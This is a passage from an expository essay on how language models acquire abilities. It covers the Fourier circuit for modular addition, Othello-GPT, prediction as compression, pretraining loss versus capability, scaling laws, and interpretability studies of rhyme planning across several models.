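2. The attention and feed-forward parts combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate c, the output matrices calculate cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
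4. They add up the results for the five frequencies, so the logit of c is approximately Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), where α_k is the weight of each frequency.

A cosine is at most 1, and for the correct answer all five cosines equal 1. The table shows some scores for 100 + 50 when all the weights α_k are 1.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
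| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |

At frequency 14 alone, 45 would score 0.998 and almost tie with the correct answer, 37. Adding the other frequencies separates them, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 53 and 21, reach only 2.59. The algorithm explains why 37 comes first and why 38 scores far below 53, although 38 is much closer to 37. The network's actual weights are not all equal, so its totals differ from these.

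One might wonder how a network can multiply cosines in step 2 when its feed-forward part only adds numbers and sets negative results to zero. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this is possible in a related network without attention. Each hidden unit calculates

max(0, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts. Cutting off the negative values produces terms that depend on a and b together, and with suitable output weights the unwanted terms cancel when the network averages over many units. As the number of units grows, the probability that the correct answer comes first approaches 1.

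Nanda and colleagues tested their account at several points inside the network. The embedding table mainly used six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that turns the 512 hidden units into logits depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the formulas in step 2 explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations. A simple formula with one frequency described each of 433 of the 512 units well. Replacing those units' activations with the values from their formulas raised the error by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

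In ablation tests, removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the error much larger, while removing other frequencies did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the hidden units' output raised the error from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

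These tests show that the account, unlike Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, is more than a formula that fits the outputs. Its steps correspond to parts of the network, and changing those parts has the predicted effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an explanatorily faithful account. It is not quite complete, because the formula in step 4 leaves 5% of the variation in the logits unexplained.

It also explains how the ability arose. Nanda and colleagues tested the network at different points in training, both with only the five frequencies and without them, and found that the circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs did not jump until about 8,000 passes later, as training removed the memorised answers. Training removed them because it included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the circuit needs smaller weights than a memorised table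 does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never learned to handle unseen pairs.

Other researchers have found similar algorithms. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports one in a recurrent network, a different design that reads its input step by step. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that networks trained to add modulo 31 also rely on a few frequencies. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

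### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer the most developed argument from such findings to a conclusion about what language models can do. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how things are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding, each based on a different kind of internal structure:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this for descriptions and pictures of the bridge.
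- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and can keep track of facts that change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them, as the circuit for modular addition does.

Each tier helps a model handle a different kind of new case: an unfamiliar description of the bridge, a situation that has just changed, or a sum missing from the training data. The tiers are therefore relevant to capabilities as well as to the meaning of "understanding".

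Proponents' main evidence that language models keep track of changing facts comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. It never saw a board or the rules. A single move can change the colour of many discs, so the list doesn't directly show what is on each square. The model still almost always chose legal moves, even in games that began with an opening that researchers had left out of its training data. Researchers also trained probes that could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations.

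Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that a successful probe proves little. Someone with the right knowledge could detect jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, but nobody would say that the climate model understands them. They give three replies. First, simple linear probes can read the board once researchers look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", so the information is stored in an orderly form. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so their arrangement resembles the board. Third, when researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

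The second reply is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model uses this arrangement, and that an earlier study found a fainter version of it even in probes trained on random transformations of the moves. The third is the strongest because it shows that the model uses its record of the board, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Altering the jet stream inside a climate model would also change the weather it predicts, without showing that the model understands anything. Whether a model understands hardly matters for explaining an ability, however. The simulated jet stream helps explain the climate model's forecasts, and the internal board helps explain Othello-GPT's legal moves.

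Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms in models, in which general circuits operate alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts. Towards the end of a game, for instance, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board. In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann add that finding a shortcut doesn't prove that a model lacks a sound procedure, because several rough methods can be reliable in combination. In the addition network, for example, each frequency on its own barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones, but the five together do so easily.

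They also argue that a model's errors can mislead people about what it contains. Researchers trained a transformer on the turns Manhattan taxis take and concluded from its mistakes, such as impossible turns after a forced detour, that it had no accurate map of the streets. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations. They traced the mistakes to the part of the model that tracks the taxi's position, whose signal became too weak on unusual routes.

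### From small networks to large ones

Feucht and colleagues tested how well the lessons of the addition network apply to Llama-3.1-8B. To compute "six months after August", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit ordinary decimal numbers, and only later converts 14 to February. The small network's basic technique of computing with angles therefore carried over, but Llama does not apply it by moving around a circle of months, which was a natural guess because it does represent the months on a circle.

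Researchers have not explained language models as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained a network that does only one task. Understanding the one circuit in that network took a great deal of manual work, and they expected larger models to use more circuits for harder tasks. They could also check their account on all 12,769 possible inputs, whereas nobody can check every possible text. Attribution graphs partly automate the search for circuits, and researchers have used them to study abilities such as planning a rhyme, but each graph covers a single prompt and leaves some of the computation unexplained.

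The addition network gives some support to Explanatory Optimism. Hardly anyone would think of adding two numbers by combining five rotations, yet people can follow the method once someone has found it. But the researchers knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute, an advantage they would not have when studying how a model writes a couplet. In the study of recurrent networks, researchers chose modular addition partly because it was clear what a good solution should look like.

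## The case for a general theory of intelligence or of learning

Knowing every circuit in one model would not explain why training on text should produce a network that can debug code, translate and write poetry. Some researchers look for that explanation in a general theory of intelligence or of learning. One proposal is that intelligence consists in prediction, so a good enough predictor of text must become able to do most of what people do with text. Another is that neural networks acquire abilities according to general laws of training, which researchers could discover much as physicists discovered the laws of motion.

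### Prediction as compression

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the mathematician Claude Shannon linked prediction to the length of messages. If a predictor gives a symbol the probability p, an ideal code based on that prediction spends

log₂(1/p) bits

on the symbol. A token with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Suppose that four tokens occur with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly the ideal lengths, and a long message averages 1.75 bits per token. Someone who thought all four tokens equally likely would spend 2 bits on each. The extra quarter of a bit is the cost of predicting badly.

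The next-token error is the same quantity in different units. In the kettle example, the error was 0.17 for "boil" and 3.17 for "sing". Dividing by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, gives about 0.25 bits and 4.6 bits. Arithmetic coding can store a whole text in almost exactly the total number of bits for its tokens, if the receiver has the same model. Training a network to predict text therefore also makes it better at compressing text.

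Shannon later tested how well people predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Volunteers guessed a passage letter by letter, and he recorded how many guesses each letter took. Most letters took only one, so the list of numbers was easier to compress than the passage. An identical twin who always made the same guesses could have turned the list back into the text. Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.7 for letters drawn at random. The volunteers drew on what they knew about spelling, grammar and the world. According to the compression view, knowledge of any kind makes data easier to compress. For example, anyone who can multiply can replace a list of the first thousand square numbers with a one-line description.

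### Ideal predictors and ideal agents

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealized method of prediction. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and predicts by weighted vote. After a long run of 010101, a program that prints "01" forever might be 20 bits shorter than one that prints the same digits and then switches to zeros, so it would have about a million times the weight. Solomonoff proved that if some program generates the data, the method's total expected error stays finite however long the data continue, and that the limit is lower when that program is shorter. No computer can run the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish.

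Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where μ ranges over all environments that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An agent scores well by achieving goals in many environments, and simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, predicts with Solomonoff's method and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. On this account prediction is the larger part of intelligence, and the rest is choosing actions in the light of it.

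Nobody can compute the score. It also depends on the programming language in which K is measured, and Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure entirely subjective. The formula ranks agents by intelligence, but it is hard to use it to explain a particular ability, such as writing sonnets, because that ability barely affects the score. A program that simulates an environment where good English verse earns rewards must contain a good deal of English, so it would be at least thousands of bits long, and success there would add less than 2^(−1000) to an agent's score.

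In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recorded speech. It shrank the pictures to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, the standard formats. The model had evidently learned something from predicting text that also applied to pictures and sound. However, decoding the files requires Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while each collection of data was only about one gigabyte.

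### Does lower error bring new abilities?

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that one number tracks general ability. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the average next-token error of the company's base models on a sample of its own code held out of training. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought, scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the error, so an error of 0.99 is like choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 is like choosing among 2.1.

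These seemingly small differences may be a large share of the error a model can avoid, because part of any text is unpredictable. Nobody knows how large that part is. On OpenAI's code, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible error were 0.6, and about a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible error, smaller gains in prediction will bring larger gains in intelligence.

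Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. But Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error, and expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asks how much of the correlation arises only because everything about these models was improving at the same time.

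The timing of the mathematical breakthroughs is weak evidence that lower error brings new abilities. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The breakthroughs came during the faster period, but this is a single coincidence in time, and developers also changed other things in 2026.

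The slow period is more informative, because thezvi notes that pretraining error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, and compared pretraining error with scores on a general index of capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

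| Model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with nearly the same error, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5, which predicted text better. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal errors but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that pretraining error tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one, because reinforcement learning adds so much.

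It is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning added by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and explicit reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on Epoch AI's other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

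Pachocki lists as one weakness of the measure that it ignores advances outside pretraining. A defender could still argue that pretraining had already given GPT-4o the abilities of o3, and that later training only drew them out. This is hard to test unless someone can identify a latent ability before later training reveals it. Researchers can sample many answers from a base model and check whether any are right, but one right answer in a million attempts could be a latent ability or luck. Without an independent measure of latent ability, the claim that pretraining error determines it would fit any set of scores.

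### A proof about long passages

Pachocki's evidence is a correlation. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a mathematical reason why training a model to predict one token at a time should also improve the longer passages it writes. They consider a program used to distinguish the model's text from the training documents by checking the next k tokens. For example, it might flag passages with an unclosed bracket or a wrong step in a calculation. If it flags the model's passages 10 percentage points more often than genuine ones, its advantage is 0.1.

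Cao and Vempala prove that anyone who had such a program could use it to improve the model's predictions. They would make flagged continuations slightly less probable, by a factor of e^(−a) for an advantage of a, and rescale the rest. This reduces the average next-token error by at least

a² / (4k)

So if no slightly larger network can reduce the error by that much, no checking program of limited size has an advantage of a. The developer doesn't need the checking program, or even need to know what it would check. In the proof, the developer trains a network of one size, then a slightly larger one, and keeps the smaller if the larger improves too little. Two sizes are enough with a probability of at least 90%.

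With passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.000025. A fault that a checker could notice quite often might therefore change next-token error very little, which makes Pachocki's claim about small gains more plausible.

The theorem concerns recurrent networks rather than transformers, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible error for a network of a given size, which real training may not do. The required size grows moderately with k, but the proof's limit on how many steps the network may take grows exponentially. There are also passages that a person can write easily but a model cannot. For example, a person can write "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" followed by the right answer by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model has to produce the large number before the factors, and for large enough numbers it will fail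 if factoring is as hard as most experts believe. The theorem also compares a model with its training documents, so a model that perfectly matched documents full of mistakes would make the same mistakes.

Within these limits, the result helps to explain why training on text can produce coherent proofs and programs, but it doesn't explain how a trained network produces them. Two networks might both close every bracket in their code correctly, one by keeping a running count of open brackets and the other by keeping a list of their types and positions. The theorem's conclusion holds for any network that predicts well enough, so if both have reached the lowest possible error, it applies equally to both and can't distinguish their mechanisms. An engineer who wants to know which programs will make the first network fail has to look inside it.

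### Efficiency instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far new tasks differ from those it has met. He rejects performance as a measure of intelligence because a program with enough stored positions or practice games can play chess well and still be unable to learn anything else. If one system reaches a given standard at chess after ten games and another after ten million, Chollet's definition ranks the first higher, provided that it didn't start with more knowledge of chess.

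By this standard, a language model's final error is the wrong measure, because it leaves out how much data the model needed to reach it. Olmo 3, for example, trained on vastly more language than any child hears. But compression can measure efficiency too. Suppose the sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and update it identically after each token. The length of the whole message is then the sum of the errors the network makes while it learns, so a fast learner produces a shorter message than a slow one that ends up equally good. The sender doesn't have to transmit the weights either, so the objection about Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes no longer applies. Chollet's definition and the compression view therefore differ more on whether today's trained models are intelligent than on ideal learners.

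In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat denies that language models are models of intelligence. Roitblat argues that they turn every problem into one of learning patterns in language, and that people do most of the work by choosing the problems, the design of the network and the data. Roitblat adds that we can't tell from a correct solution which method produced it. This is right, and it applies to compression too, because different methods can achieve the same low error. The claim that people do most of the work is less convincing now. People still pose the mathematical problems and design the networks, but in the proofs of 2026 a large part of solving the problem was finding constructions that no person had supplied.

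Chollet and Roitblat disagree with Legg and Hutter about which systems are intelligent, but their accounts have the same limitation as the formula for Υ. A rule that ranks systems by reward, compression or efficiency does not describe how any of them gets from a question to an answer.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, look for general principles in training itself. They think the main obstacle to a theory is the complex way a network's design, data, objective and learning rule interact, but that this complexity hides simple regularities. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe how data moves a network's weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory will emerge.

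They begin with simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly. A deep linear network, for example, is a stack of matrices with no non-linear functions in between. In a well-chosen two-layer case, the strength u with which the network has learned one component of its task follows the rule

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where s is the component's full strength. Suppose that two components, with full strengths of 4 and 1, both start at 0.001. The stronger one is half learned at time 1.04 and the weaker at time 3.45. When the stronger is half learned, the weaker has reached less than 1% of its full strength. Each component stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off. A smooth rule therefore produces what looks like a series of sudden discoveries, in a predictable order.

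Other results concern limits, such as networks with infinitely many units per layer. In this limit, a theorist can describe the units collectively without tracking each one, as physicists do with the particles in a gas. Work on this limit revealed two learning regimes, which researchers call lazy and rich. Simon and colleagues illustrate them with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 30, it learned in the lazy regime, and its weights hardly moved during training although its error fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, it learned in the rich regime, and its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the other network used. A falling error does not show which regime a network is in, but the distinction matters for interpretability because only a network in the rich regime builds new features to fit its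 data.

The third line of evidence consists of simple laws that researchers first found by experiment. For example, the error surface becomes more sharply curved during training until its greatest curvature settles near 2/η, where η is the size of the training steps. The value 2/η comes from the simple case of a curve with error ½cx², where each step turns x into (1 − ηc)x. If the curvature c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Theorists have partly explained why real networks stay near this threshold instead of diverging.

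Theorists have also begun to explain the settings that developers used to choose by trial and error. For example, if developers double both the step size and the number of examples per step, and take half as many steps, simple training follows almost the same path as before. Simon and colleagues also cite behaviour that recurs across networks of different designs, such as similar internal representations, as a guide to what a theory should explain.

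They acknowledge that solvable non-linear networks each capture only part of realistic learning, and that no framework unites them. The theory they foresee would predict averages and other coarse statistics, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. They don't want it to describe everything, because a theory as detailed as the networks themselves would be useless.

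Simon and colleagues propose that learning mechanics should become the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. A successful learning mechanics might show that networks of a certain kind must learn common patterns before rare ones, while interpretability researchers would find out how one of those networks rhymes. Physicists developed thermodynamics after engineers had built steam engines, and it went on to explain much more than engines. Simon and colleagues hope that principles of learning found in artificial networks will likewise apply to brains, which would make learning mechanics part of a theory of intelligence.

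### Scaling laws

Simon and colleagues' best-known example of a simple law is the way in which next-token error falls as networks grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.99. For roughly the same amount of computation, a model with only 70 billion weights could train on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives that model 1.94. DeepMind built the smaller model, which was Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

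A formula that correctly implies developers should build a smaller model does more than describe past results. But like Balmer's formula for hydrogen, it gives correct numbers without showing where they come from. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the error follows a power law or what sets the exponents. Candidate explanations appeal to the geometry of the data, superposition, and the range of patterns in a task, but none reliably predicts the exponents in advance.

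Scaling laws also apply only while the method stays the same. When developers multiply the number of weights by ten, the second term of the formula shrinks to 46% of its value, and each further tenfold increase reduces it by a smaller amount. If N and D grow at steady rates, improvement should slow down, but at OpenAI it sped up in 2026. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI also mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent automation. Both accounts are compatible with each method having its own scaling law, but such a law could not have predicted when a better method would arrive.

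The formula also has no term for any particular ability, so it can't distinguish a model that is good at verse and bad at arithmetic from one with the opposite strengths if their average error is the same. To infer abilities from error, researchers need a further hypothesis about what networks learn as the error falls.

### Skills in discrete units

Eric Michaud, who is also one of Simon's co-authors, proposed such a hypothesis with colleagues in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suggest that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful skills first. The usefulness of a skill depends on how often text calls for it, and this frequency falls off as a power of its rank. If the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to

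1 / k^(1+α)

then a network that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors on the tokens that need the others, and their total share is roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

If the number of skills a network learns, n, grows in proportion to its number of weights, the error follows a power law like the one researchers observe. With an exponent of α = 0.5, a network that went from 100 skills to 400 would halve its avoidable error. The error curve looks smooth even if the network learns each skill suddenly, because each one removes only a small part of the total error. The modular-addition network, the standard case of sudden generalisation, would be one such step seen in isolation.

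Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an artificial collection of hundreds of small puzzles, some much more common than others. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, while its average error fell along a power law. They also used a small language model to group tokens whose prediction errors would push the weights in similar directions. Some groups resembled skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence or starting a new line in text with a fixed line width.

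The hypothesis also predicts how the exponents relate. A network needs to see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, so rare skills require much more data. If the exponent for weights is α, the exponent for data is therefore α/(1 + α), which is always smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.34 for weights, which implies 0.25 for data, fairly close to the 0.28 they found. But an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated 0.076 for weights and 0.095 for data, so the exponent for data was larger, contrary to the prediction. Neither comparison is conclusive, because estimates of these exponents depend on the details of training.

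Evidence from ordinary training is also mixed. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that the error on individual examples often drops suddenly, although averaging hides this. Such drops would be expected if networks learn discrete skills. But the study also found sudden increases, and the simplest version of the hypothesis does not account for skills that a network learns and then loses.

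Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly even when no discrete skills are involved. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some apparent jumps come from how researchers score tests. Suppose a sum counts as correct only if all 20 tokens of the answer are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will get 12% of the sums right. At 95% it will get 36%, and at 99% it will get 82%. Gradual improvement on single tokens therefore produces a steep rise in the score. To distinguish this from a sudden discovery by the model, researchers have to track the error on single tokens or look for the circuit as it forms.

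The discrete-skills hypothesis could explain why GPT-4 struggled with rare ciphers, but only if each cipher shift is a separate skill, which McCoy and colleagues' results do not settle. To make predictions with the hypothesis, a researcher needs a list of skills that isn't drawn from what the model can already do. Frequency in the training data is even less useful for predicting ability in research mathematics, because a new proof may combine familiar steps in an order that no text contains. Counting how often each step occurs would not show when a network becomes able to combine them.

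## Verse and code inside the model

Interpretability researchers have looked inside trained models for the mechanisms that find a rhyme or keep track of a variable. General theories of learning don't describe how a particular network does either. Verse has been easier to study than code, partly because a computer can check a rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary.

### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

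A model that writes one token at a time could rhyme by improvising, writing most of the line without regard to its ending and choosing a rhyming word only when one is due. It could also plan, by representing a possible last word before starting the line and using that representation to shape the words leading up to it. Planning in this sense doesn't require conscious deliberation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes, and initially expected it to improvise.

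"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The prompt gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An attribution graph traced backwards from "rabbit" showed that an important group of features was active at the newline, the token for the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which helped to raise the logit of "rabbit" several words later.

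An attribution graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". The middle of the line also changed, since "like a" fits a line ending in "rabbit" but not one ending in "habit". A second graph, for the word "like", showed the same "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. The researchers also suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted one for "green", one token at a time. This affected the last word only at the newline.

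They then inserted the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the inserted feature overrode the rhyme. Both lines lead naturally to their new endings, but they were selected from the successful cases. The 70% figure counts only last words, so it doesn't measure how often the rest of the line changed to fit.

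Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may sometimes write without planning ahead.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot example with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the newline, the descriptions mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". Such descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers tested one by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to Opus's own activation at the newline. Opus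 then wrote that the man's hunger was "like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors at Google DeepMind, used a simpler method on 23 downloadable models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights each. To steer a model from rhymes on "sick" to rhymes on "pain", the researchers averaged its activations at the end of many lines of each kind, took the difference between the two averages, and multiplied it by 1.5. They then added the result at a single token at the end of a new first line. They tested 20 pairs of rhymes and sampled 1,000 couplets for each pair.

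In one couplet, the first line ended with "a bird's wing" and Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming. The effect appeared even in models with 1 billion weights, the smallest in the study.

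The researchers also tested whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word, then asked the model to supply a last word. For example, given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model should often supply "trick" if the earlier words led up to it. All 23 models supplied the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate, so steering had changed the middle of the line too.

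In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of steering's effect to two attention heads that read from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In four couplets, giving only these two heads their activations from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the effect on the logits.

Steering at the end of the first line would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises. Such a model does not use the rhyme until the last word is due, when it attends to "wing" and picks a word that sounds like it. If researchers alter the activation at "wing" to resemble the one for "light", the model will pick a different rhyme without having planned anything. The changes in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning, but they could have another explanation. In poems, a line that follows one ending in "bright" may often mention the moon or stars because it is likely to end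 in "night". A model could learn that association without representing "night" in advance.

### Which token carries the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether a model reads the rhyme for the second line from the last word of the first line or from the newline after it. They copied activations at one of these positions between runs on first lines with different rhymes. If the model has moved the rhyme to the newline and reads it from there, copying the newline activations should change the second line's rhyme. If it still reads the rhyme from the last word, only copying the activations at that word should have this effect.

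Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline, most clearly in the largest models of all three families tested, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information. In Gemma, changing the activations at the last word before the newline changed the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30 this stopped working, and changing the activations at the newline began to change the rhyme. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the word to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, changing the newline activations had almost no effect at any layer. These models contained the information but made little use of it, as with the ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond example.

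*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for Haiku's mechanism in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and did not find it. Inserting a word's feature at the newline had a strong effect, but only on the next token. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the inserted "around" and ends with the poem's own rhyme.

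These tests may have failed because Jacopin chose the wrong features. Jacopin therefore also replaced the newline's whole activation in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. This hardly changed the rhyme, as the last row of the table shows.

| Model | What researchers changed at the newline | How often the ending followed |
|---|---|---|
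| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inserted a feature for a word | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Edited the description of the activation | About 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Copied the activation from another couplet | 63% at the best layer |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Copied the activation from another couplet | Close to 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Copied the activation from another poem | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no change |

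The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the figure for Opus comes from one couplet and the figure for Gemma 3 27B from five pairs of prompts. But the gap between the first three rows and the last two is too large to be due to the scoring. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B. Jacopin treats the negative result as a limit on where Haiku's mechanism occurs, rather than a refutation of it.

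A model may still plan without using the newline. Every position in the second line can attend to the last word of the first line, so the model could work out a suitable ending again at each step.

### Whether the line prepares for its ending

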